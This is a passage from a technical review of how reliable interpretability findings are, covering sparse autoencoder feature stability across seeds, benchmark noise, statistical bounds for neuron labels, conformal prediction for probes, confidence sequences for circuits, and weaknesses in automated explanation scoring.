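Few researchers have the compute to train 96 dictionaries, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single dictionary. They trained three TopK dictionaries, each with 8,192 features, for Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out features with a match in only one. They then gave a simple classifier six statistics from a single run to predict stability, including how often the feature activates, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it.

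With 64 active features, the AUROC for ranking stable features above unstable ones averaged 0.869 over the three runs. The table shows one run at each sparsity level, after training on a billion tokens.

| Active features per token | Features active often enough to test | Stable features | AUROC, all six statistics | AUROC, frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
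| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

At 256, most features never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear in another run was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. Crowded features were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the ones found in every run. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. This suggests that the runs had found the same feature, and that crowded features don't match simply because many directions lie nearby.

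A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.414, worse than chance, but rose to 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

These results show that the classifier ranks features well, but its output isn't a calibrated probability. Lim and colleagues gave the stable and unstable groups equal total weight in training, although 76% of the labelled features were stable at 64 active features. If the classifier is otherwise accurate, features it scores at 50% will be stable about 76% of the time. Recalibrating on held-out features could correct this. The labels are also rough, because a feature with a 70% chance of reappearing in each other run would appear in both 49% of the time and count as stable. A check with five seeds did not weaken the results.

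### Combining several dictionaries

Ensembles are a common way to measure uncertainty in machine learning, because disagreement among separately trained models indicates uncertainty. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) uses them mainly to improve reconstruction. One version trains eight dictionaries from different random starts and averages their reconstructions, which is equivalent to putting all their features into one list and dividing each feature's strength by eight. In another version, called boosting, each dictionary learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed.

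On Gemma-2-2B, the explained variance was 97.4% with averaging and 99.5% with boosting, compared with 94.8% for a single dictionary with as many features. The stability score, which is the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match in any other run, was 0.63 with averaging and 0.58 with boosting, compared with 0.27 for the single dictionary.

Such a score doesn't mean the individual features are more trustworthy. Gadgil and colleagues compared five runs, so a feature from a single dictionary could have a match in any of four others, while a feature from an averaged ensemble could have one in any of 32. If a feature has an independent 10% chance of reappearing in each dictionary, its chance of at least one match rises from 34% to 97%. The ensemble also keeps features that appear in only one member, without marking them as such.

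Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help reconstruction.

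### Dictionaries with probabilities built in

Seed stability describes a feature as a whole, but an auditor may also want to know how likely the feature is to be present in a particular activation. An ordinary dictionary gives only a strength, and a feature with a strength of 8 isn't necessarily twice as likely to be present as one with a strength of 4.

*Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a random gate to the features. The gate follows a Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth version of a coin toss that lets training adjust the odds gradually. According to the abstract, this makes feature strengths "more correlated with the confidence of feature presence". On GPT-2 and Qwen3, the main results are better trade-offs than earlier dictionaries when few features are active, and fewer features that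 never activate. The abstract doesn't mention a test of calibration, and a correlation with confidence wouldn't show that the strengths are calibrated.

A proper test could use artificial activations, because the researcher knows which features are present in each one. For a real network, researchers would first need a definition of when a feature is present that doesn't depend on the dictionary.

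Other probabilistic designs have different aims. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes adding random noise to each feature's strength as a design choice to control how broad or specific the features are, not as an estimate of doubt. The noise limits the information a feature can carry to about ½ ln(1 + signal variance ÷ noise variance), which is half a bit when the two variances are equal.

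### Noise in the scores for dictionaries

Researchers choose between types of dictionary by their scores on benchmarks, and these scores also vary between runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. He first ran each test five times on one fixed dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's own random choices. From the standard deviation *s* of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

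smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s*

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

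Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, corrects a biased probe. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting features linked to one category harms only the probe for that category. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference between scores is nearly as large as the score itself.

Chanin then included the noise from training by training four variants of one dictionary design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the variants from this noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trains each variant once could therefore report an improvement that disappears with another seed.

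Some scores were also misleading in ways that repeating training wouldn't fix. With 500 features deleted, scores on both deletion tests fell as training went on. On artificial activations, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends against using either test. Reconstruction scores have little noise, but they can also mislead. In an artificial test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of dictionary explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features.

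### What seed stability is a probability of

A feature's reappearance probability is the chance that training a new dictionary from a different random start, with the same network, text and settings, will produce a direction within about 45 degrees of that feature's direction. A researcher can test the calibration of these probabilities without knowing what the network represents. For example, she can estimate them from 50 dictionaries, then check whether features given a probability of 80% reappear in about 80% of the next 45 dictionaries.

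Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same text in the same order for every run, so their figures leave out variation due to the text. Different text might make features less stable, but testing this by bootstrapping billions of tokens would take a lot of storage.

Checking whether features are stable across training runs rules out some false findings. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, although many still had labels with high scores. But every run uses the same loss, so they can all distort the network's activations in the same way, and features produced by that distortion could also be stable.

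A feature can also be stable when its label is wrong. For example, a language model might label a feature "deception" because its strongest examples are lies told by characters in novels, when the feature actually responds to quoted speech. The label would be wrong even if the feature reappeared in all 95 other dictionaries. Lim and colleagues showed that matched features are active on the same tokens, but not that they have the same effects in the network.

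An unstable feature can also have an accurate label. In one example from Paulo and Belrose, a language model explained a feature as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else.

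## Guarantees from finite samples and the assumptions behind them

Retraining a dictionary or resampling prompts shows how much a finding varies, but it doesn't bound how wrong the finding can be. Some statistical theorems do bound that error, provided the data meet certain conditions. Researchers have recently applied them to neuron labels, probes and circuit experiments. Each guarantee covers one measured quantity, and two of the published guarantees don't follow from the procedures used to support them.

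### An error bound for neuron labels

One way to label a neuron is to pick, from a list of candidate concepts such as "cat" or "signage", the one that best matches the neuron's activity on a set of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) calculates how far the match on those images can be from the match on all images of the same kind. The analysis also applies to dictionary features and probes.

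Suppose the neuron counts as active on the 5% of images where its activation is highest, and someone has marked which images contain each concept. Accuracy is the share of images on which the two agree: either the neuron is active and the concept is present, or neither is the case. For one concept chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of *n* images,

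|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 0.014.

The researcher, however, picks the best of many concepts, and the winner may owe its place partly to luck. Yan and colleagues therefore split δ equally among the candidates. If the bound for each of |*C*| candidates fails with probability at most δ/|*C*|, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. For all candidates at once, the error is then at most

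*r* = √(ln(2|*C*|/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With 1,000 candidates, *r* is 0.023. The winner's true accuracy may be as much as 0.023 lower than measured, and another concept's may be as much as 0.023 higher. Since the winner had the highest measured accuracy, its true accuracy is within 2*r*, or 0.046, of the best on the list. A longer list increases *r* only slightly, because *r* depends on the logarithm of the list's length. With 20,000 candidates, *r* is 0.026.

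Other measures of match use fewer of the images, which weakens the bound. The table assumes the same 10,000 images and 1,000 candidates, and a concept that appears in 10 of the images.

| Measure | Images that count | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Precision: share of active images that contain the concept | 500 | 0.10 |
| Overlap: images with both ÷ images with at least one | about 500 | 0.10 |
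| Recall: share of images with the concept on which the neuron is active | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC: ranking images with the concept above the rest | about 10 | 0.73 |

A bound of 0.73 is useless for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. To estimate recall to within 0.023, the researcher would need 10,000 images that contain the concept, which means collecting about ten million images in total. In simulations by Yan and colleagues with a concept this rare, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than the other measures.

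Accuracy has the tightest bound, but it is a poor way to tell concepts apart. In one of the simulated cases, the neuron is active and the concept present on 3% of images, and each occurs without the other on 2%. The accuracy is 96%, but a concept that never appears would have an accuracy of 95%, because the neuron is inactive on 95% of images. The difference of 0.01 is well within the 0.046 that the theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't rule out the procedure picking the concept that never appears.

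The theorem also assumes that the images are independent random draws from the population of interest. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but responds to markings used by one hospital. If the markings and the opacities usually occur together in the images, the label "lung opacity" can score well no matter how many images the researcher adds. The bound would be correct for that population but would not apply to X-rays from another hospital.

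### Bootstrap lists of labels

The chosen label can depend heavily on the images. CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model trained on images and captions to score candidate words, labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on how many images it was given. Yan and colleagues propose reporting a list of labels instead of one. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, draws 100 bootstrap datasets from the images and labels the neuron once using each. It then adds labels to the list, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If 70 runs give "bus", 20 give "train" and 6 give "tram", the list contains all three.

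They applied the bootstrap to CLIP-Dissect and to NetDissect, which compares a neuron's activity with regions people have marked in images. The table gives averages over neurons in three image classifiers.

| Labelling method and classifier | Runs won by the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
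| CLIP-Dissect, ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 |
| NetDissect, ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| NetDissect, ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| NetDissect, ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |

A single NetDissect label for a ConvNeXt neuron would probably change with another sample of images. Checking this by resampling the images takes little extra computation, because the program computes the activations only once. In one test, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

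These figures measure stability. Yan and colleagues also offer a theorem about coverage, a lower limit on the probability that the list contains the right label. It has two assumptions:

- The right label is among the candidates.
- Its true score is higher than every other candidate's by at least some margin Δ.

They use the margin to derive *p*, an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks a wrong label. For accuracy, the formula is *p* = 2|*C*| × e^(−*n*Δ²/2). With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and a margin of 0.05, *p* is 0.7%. With a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 270, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Researchers don't know the margin for a real neuron, and it will be tiny if the candidates include near-synonyms such as "sign" and "signage". When the margin is large enough for the formula to give a useful limit, the ordinary top label is already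 very likely to be right, so a list adds little.

A more serious problem is that the proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, even though they all reuse images from the original dataset. Suppose there is a 5% chance that those images favour a wrong label so strongly that it wins every run. Then 5% of the time the list will contain only that wrong label, and drawing more resamples won't help. If each run had its own independent dataset, the chance of a wrong label winning all 100 would be practically zero.

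The December 2025 version of the paper also prints two different limits. If *K* is the number of runs and *k* the number that the list accounts for, they are

- in the theorem: Σ (*K* choose *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *i*)
- at the end of the proof: Σ (*K* choose *i*) (1 − *p*)^*i* *p*^(*K* − *i*)

with *i* running from 0 to *K* − *k* − 1 in both. For *K* = 100, *k* = 95 and *p* = 0.05, the first is the probability of at most four wrong runs, which is 44%. The second is the probability of at most four correct runs, which is practically zero. If all 100 runs agree on one label, both sums are empty, so the most stable result possible would come with a guarantee of 0%. With truly independent runs, the first sum should continue to *k* − 1, because the list can miss the right label only if all *k* of its runs are wrong. Even the corrected formula would not apply to resamples of one dataset.

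The earlier error bound does justify reporting a list of candidates. If every measured score is within *r* of the true one, the best candidate's measured score can't be more than 2*r* below the highest. A researcher who keeps every candidate within 2*r* of the top therefore has at least a 95% chance of including the best one, with no assumption about the margin. But the list may be long. With accuracy as the measure and 10,000 images, it would include every candidate within 0.046 of the highest measured score, which could be most of the rare concepts.

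### Conformal prediction for probes

Conformal prediction converts a classifier's outputs into sets of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a probe predicts, from a chatbot's activations on a prompt, whether the chatbot will refuse or comply. A researcher takes 99 prompts that she didn't use to train the probe and observes what the chatbot does with each. For each prompt she records a score, which is 1 minus the probability the probe gave the actual behaviour. For 90% coverage, she uses the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. On a new prompt, she reports every behaviour whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

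If the cutoff is 0.7, she reports the set of behaviours to which the probe assigns at least 30% probability. When the probe assigns 80% to refusal, the set contains only "refuse". When it assigns 60% to refusal, the set contains both behaviours, so the result is inconclusive. With *n* prompts and an allowed error rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method works if the 99 prompts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning any ordering of them is equally likely. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The probe doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, because a bad probe just produces larger sets.

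*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the activations of BERT and a related model, and explains what can invalidate the guarantee. For instance, the researcher must not filter the calibration cases by whether the model got them right, because new cases arrive unfiltered. If she dropped the errors, her cutoff would be too low and her prediction sets too small.

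The 90% or 95% coverage is also an average over all cases. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 prompts are successful jailbreaks, meaning they get a model to break its safety rules. A probe could miss all 50 and still reach 95% coverage by being right about the other 950. Vellore and Jha describe the standard remedy of calibrating separately on each class. For 95% coverage of jailbreaks, the researcher needs at least 19 of them in her calibration data, because with fewer the method includes "jailbreak" in every set.

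Coverage also differs from accuracy on the cases where the probe's set contains only one behaviour. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain both behaviours, and so always include the correct one, while the other 200 contain one behaviour and are right half the time. Coverage is the promised 90%, but an auditor who acts only on the one-behaviour sets will be wrong half the time.

### Predicting what a model will do

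This difference matters for the best-known use of the method on language models. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict what the model would do before it generated any text. Each probe used the activations of one middle layer at the last token of the prompt. In the main experiment, the model reasoned in writing before it chose an answer, and the probe predicted that answer. If the probe's confidence was high enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning.

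Across 27 text classification datasets, this cut the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They made high-confidence predictions in 15% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset, and matched the model's behaviour in over 90% of those. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, a warning system based on such probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. Probes for predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong did little better than chance.

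Ashok and May describe their error rates as provably bounded and explain the standard conformal procedure, but they used a different rule. They chose the lowest confidence cutoff above which the probe was right on at least 90% of validation cases. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the conformal theorem doesn't cover it. If only ten validation cases lie above a cutoff, a probe with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right and passing. Trying many cutoffs gives such a probe more chances to pass by luck.

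A guarantee about confident predictions requires a confidence interval for their accuracy, corrected for the number of cutoffs tried. For a single cutoff fixed in advance, 29 correct predictions out of 29 are just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 90%.

The results are consistent with probes that often meet their target but can miss it. When Ashok and May predicted whether the model would follow a required JSON output format, the lowest accuracy among confident predictions was 84%. They also tested probes on datasets not used in training or calibration, which breaks exchangeability. The share of computation saved rose to 81%, so the probes must have been confident on more of the cases, while accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. This comparison is rough because the test covered only two of the five types of task, but an auditor needs a probe that becomes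 less confident on unfamiliar data.

Exchangeability is hard to assume for jailbreaks, because attackers write new prompts in response to the defences they meet. Predicting behaviour otherwise suits conformal methods well, because the researcher can easily get correct labels by running the model and seeing what it does. The resulting guarantee is about the model's future behaviour, not about what the layer represents.

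### Intervals that allow repeated checking

An ordinary confidence interval loses its stated coverage if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops at a favourable moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Amir Asiaee, replaces these intervals with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value.

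The method first requires the researcher to define the true value. She chooses a population of inputs, a population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the target is the average score over both populations. For a circuit in GPT-2 small, the score is the recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. "Patched" refers to a run on the corrupted prompt in which the circuit's attention heads take their values from the clean prompt. If the preference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted one and 2.6 after patching, the recovery is 3.6 ÷ 4.0, or 0.9. The method limits recovery to between 0 and 1, so a circuit is not penalized for overshooting the clean result on some prompts.

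A simple confidence sequence uses Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size and divides the 5% error among them. Sample size *n* gets

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²*n*²)

and these shares add up to 0.05. After 2,000 prompts, the interval extends 0.070 either side of the average, compared with 0.030 for an ordinary Hoeffding interval at a fixed sample size. The extra width is the price of being allowed to look at any time.

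A second construction is much tighter when the scores vary little. To test whether the true average could be *m*, it simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against *m*. After each score, the gambler's capital changes by a factor of

1 + λ(score − *m*)

where λ is a bet, between −½ and ½, fixed before the score is known. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out *m* as soon as the capital gets there. For example, if every score is 1 and the gambler bets ½ against *m* = 0.9, the capital grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 scores.

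Asiaee applied both constructions to circuits of increasing size for the task of naming the recipient. The table shows how many prompts it took to establish, with 95% confidence, that average recovery was above a threshold. The limit was 2,000 prompts.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Prompts for 0.90, Hoeffding | Prompts for 0.90, betting | Prompts for 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
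| 3 | 0.964 | not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

To check coverage, Asiaee ran 500 simulated evaluations on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping each run as soon as the interval excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs, and the 90% intervals in 93.0%. Few interpretability methods have such direct evidence of coverage. Asiaee could get it because the target is an average that can be measured almost exactly with 100,000 samples.

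All five circuits passed both thresholds, including the one with three heads and the one with 13. The test therefore shows that restoring any of these sets of heads recovers most of the behaviour on such prompts. Asiaee acknowledges that it does not show which set is the model's mechanism.

The result also depends on the chosen population of interventions. Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer of the digit network and tested how often the reduced network agreed with the original when some units took their values from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of having its value swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement above 90%. Agreement fell to 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

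Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. The method allows this by giving less weight to the interventions they oversample, so it still estimates the same quantity. In Asiaee's tests the intervals remained valid, but the approach didn't save work. Certifying a borderline network took a median of 3,800 samples when sampling was adjusted based on past failures, compared with 1,217 with plain random sampling.

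### Testing many candidates at once

The guarantee for one circuit no longer holds if the researcher tests 100 circuits and reports the best. She can divide the allowed 5% error among them, as Yan and colleagues do with candidate labels, and require 99.95% confidence for each. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies a less strict standard to dictionary features. Its procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported, below 5% even if the researcher checks the results continuously.

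The procedure compares the model's behaviour with and without each feature. Six of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small passed for the task of naming the recipient, and five of those six already had published interpretations that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs. It found features with large effects more often than those with small ones, so a feature that fails may still matter.

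A false discovery rate of 5% is close to what calibration requires, since it limits the expected share of published claims that are wrong. But each claim is only that the task depends on the feature, not that the feature's label is correct.

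## Whether scores for automated explanations track their accuracy

A language model usually writes a dictionary feature's label, such as "plural nouns", after reading texts that activate the feature. A second program then scores the label. Many of these scores run from 0 to 1, so readers can easily mistake a score of 0.8 for an 80% chance that the label is right.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

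In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored labels by simulation. GPT-4 predicted from a neuron's label alone how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. According to GPT-4, these labels accounted for most of what activated the neurons strongly.

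*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scoring methods that are cheaper than simulation. In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each of several texts. In fuzzing, the model decides whether the marked tokens in each text fit the label. Both scores are usually reported as an AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks activating texts above others, or as a balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating texts accepted and the share of other texts rejected. With Llama 70B as the scorer, 100,000 features would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

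These scores carry information about quality. People rated 81 labels, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But a user can't tell from a rank correlation how many of the labels at a given score are right.

### Three labels with the same score

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a researcher tests labels for it on ten activating texts, six with "don't" and four with "won't", and ten other texts.

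| Label and test | Activating texts accepted | Other texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't", with a scorer that makes mistakes | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.8 |
| "stop", when four of the other texts contain the word | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.8 |
| "stop", when none of the other texts contain it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

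The first label is right, the second is too narrow and the third is too broad, yet all three score 0.8. The label in the last row is also too broad, but it gets a perfect score because none of the other texts the researcher picked contain the word "stop". This will often happen if she picks them at random.

Balanced accuracy measures how well the scorer sorts texts using the label, not the probability that the label is right. If only 300 of 1,000 labels scoring 0.8 were right, a label with that score would have a 30% chance of being right. A simulation score is even less like a probability because it is a correlation, which ignores the scale of the predictions.

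### Errors in labels with high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model wrote sentences containing words that fit it, and the researchers collected other sentences containing words that activated the neuron. The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. When the researchers swapped neurons' activations between inputs, they also found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels suggested.

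They explain that a wrong label can score well when the test texts rarely include the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts: the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

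Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy in the new test, so a higher score didn't indicate a better label. But all of these labels scored at least 0.8, and a score that is uninformative within a narrow range can still separate good labels from bad ones overall. The test also counted any positive activation, however weak, which may have made some labels look less accurate than they were.

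*DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) compared scores with human judgment for dictionary features in Gemma-2-9b. Some of the 233 features in the reference set responded to no coherent pattern, and a rule based only on scores accepted 58% of those as "well-explained". However, the rule was lenient because it required an average score of only 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. One of the researchers also produced the reference labels with a language model, so they are not an independent standard.

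### Sanity checks on the measures

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 measures can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. In one example, a neuron activates on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One common measure, the share of activating images that fit the label, gives a perfect score to both "pet" and "animal", so it misses a label that is too broad. The share of fitting images that activate the neuron is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so it misses labels that are too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect score for the overlap between activating images and fitting images, because that score falls with either kind of mismatch.

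The researchers turned this idea into two tests. They started with neurons whose best-fitting concept they knew and labels marking which inputs contained it. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until the concept had twice as many. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations. The table shows how often some of the measures fell in real networks.

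| Measure | Labels missing | Extra labels | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Share of activating inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |

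The other measures that passed were F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occurred because the concepts were rare. Suppose a neuron activates on exactly the 10 images out of 10,000 that contain its concept. Doubling the number of images labeled with the concept mislabels about 10 images, only 0.1% of those without the concept. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, while overlap falls from 1 to 0.5. Dictionary features are usually rare, and balanced accuracy and AUROC are the standard measures for detection and fuzzing.

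Simulation scoring uses a correlation, which passes the extra labels test when it is calculated over all inputs. But Bills and colleagues calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, and that version fails the test.

Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, AUROC 0.77, and correlation over top and random inputs 0.66. The choice of measure therefore matters, although final-layer neurons are easier to label than most. Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement for a measure.

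### Scores that depend on the sample

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores of about 250 features changed when one part of the scoring procedure was altered. It reports reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the score from one run barely predicts the score from the next. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

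| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Some features may respond only to certain kinds of text, so part of the variation between collections could be real. But the random draw is arbitrary, and scores were still very unreliable across draws. The ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so looking only at averages would hide this problem.

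Averaging scores over repeated draws can make them more reliable. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, a detection score with a reliability of 0.18 would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation, the measured reliability was around zero, so averaging might not help at all. Low reliability can also mean that the features differ little in how well their labels fit. In either case, scores from one draw are a poor basis for choosing individual features.

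### Scoring without reading the explanation

A score can also be stable and high without depending on the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could earn high scores from how the test items were constructed.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, stores past fuzzing tests. For GPT-2 small, a typical test has 20 activating texts and five others. In the activating texts, the software marks tokens where the feature's activation is at least 30% of its peak. In the other texts, it marks a fixed number of random tokens. It bases that number on all the tokens with any activation, so it marks too many, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating texts. In the test for one feature, every activating text had one mark and every other text had two, so all 25 texts could be classified correctly by counting the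 marks.

Chen tried this rule on 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, supplying the number of marks in the non-activating texts. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. On another 500 features, a similar rule that wasn't given this number reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Chen examined four sets of scoring data or software and found usable shortcuts in three.

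| Source | Shortcut | Score of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | Non-activating texts have more marks | Balanced accuracy 0.969 |
| Neuronpedia, texts used for simulation | The strongest activation is on the middle token in 91% of activating texts | Correlation 0.732 |
| delphi, the software of Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing | One position is always marked in non-activating texts and rarely in others | Balanced accuracy 0.978 |
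| OpenAI's 2023 data, simulation | The five top-activating texts come first | Correlation 0.227 |
| SAEBench, detection | None found, because the texts have no marks | – |

On OpenAI's data, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of only 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it could not have used that order as a shortcut.

Chen tested whether language models use the shortcut by rebuilding the fuzzing tests so that both groups of texts had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule then did no better than chance, but the score from Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001. Gemini-2.0-flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating text if the text's middle token was unmarked. It may have used the position of the marks, though such texts may also be harder to judge.

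Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order. This is weak reassurance, because the test covered only 49 features and failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted.

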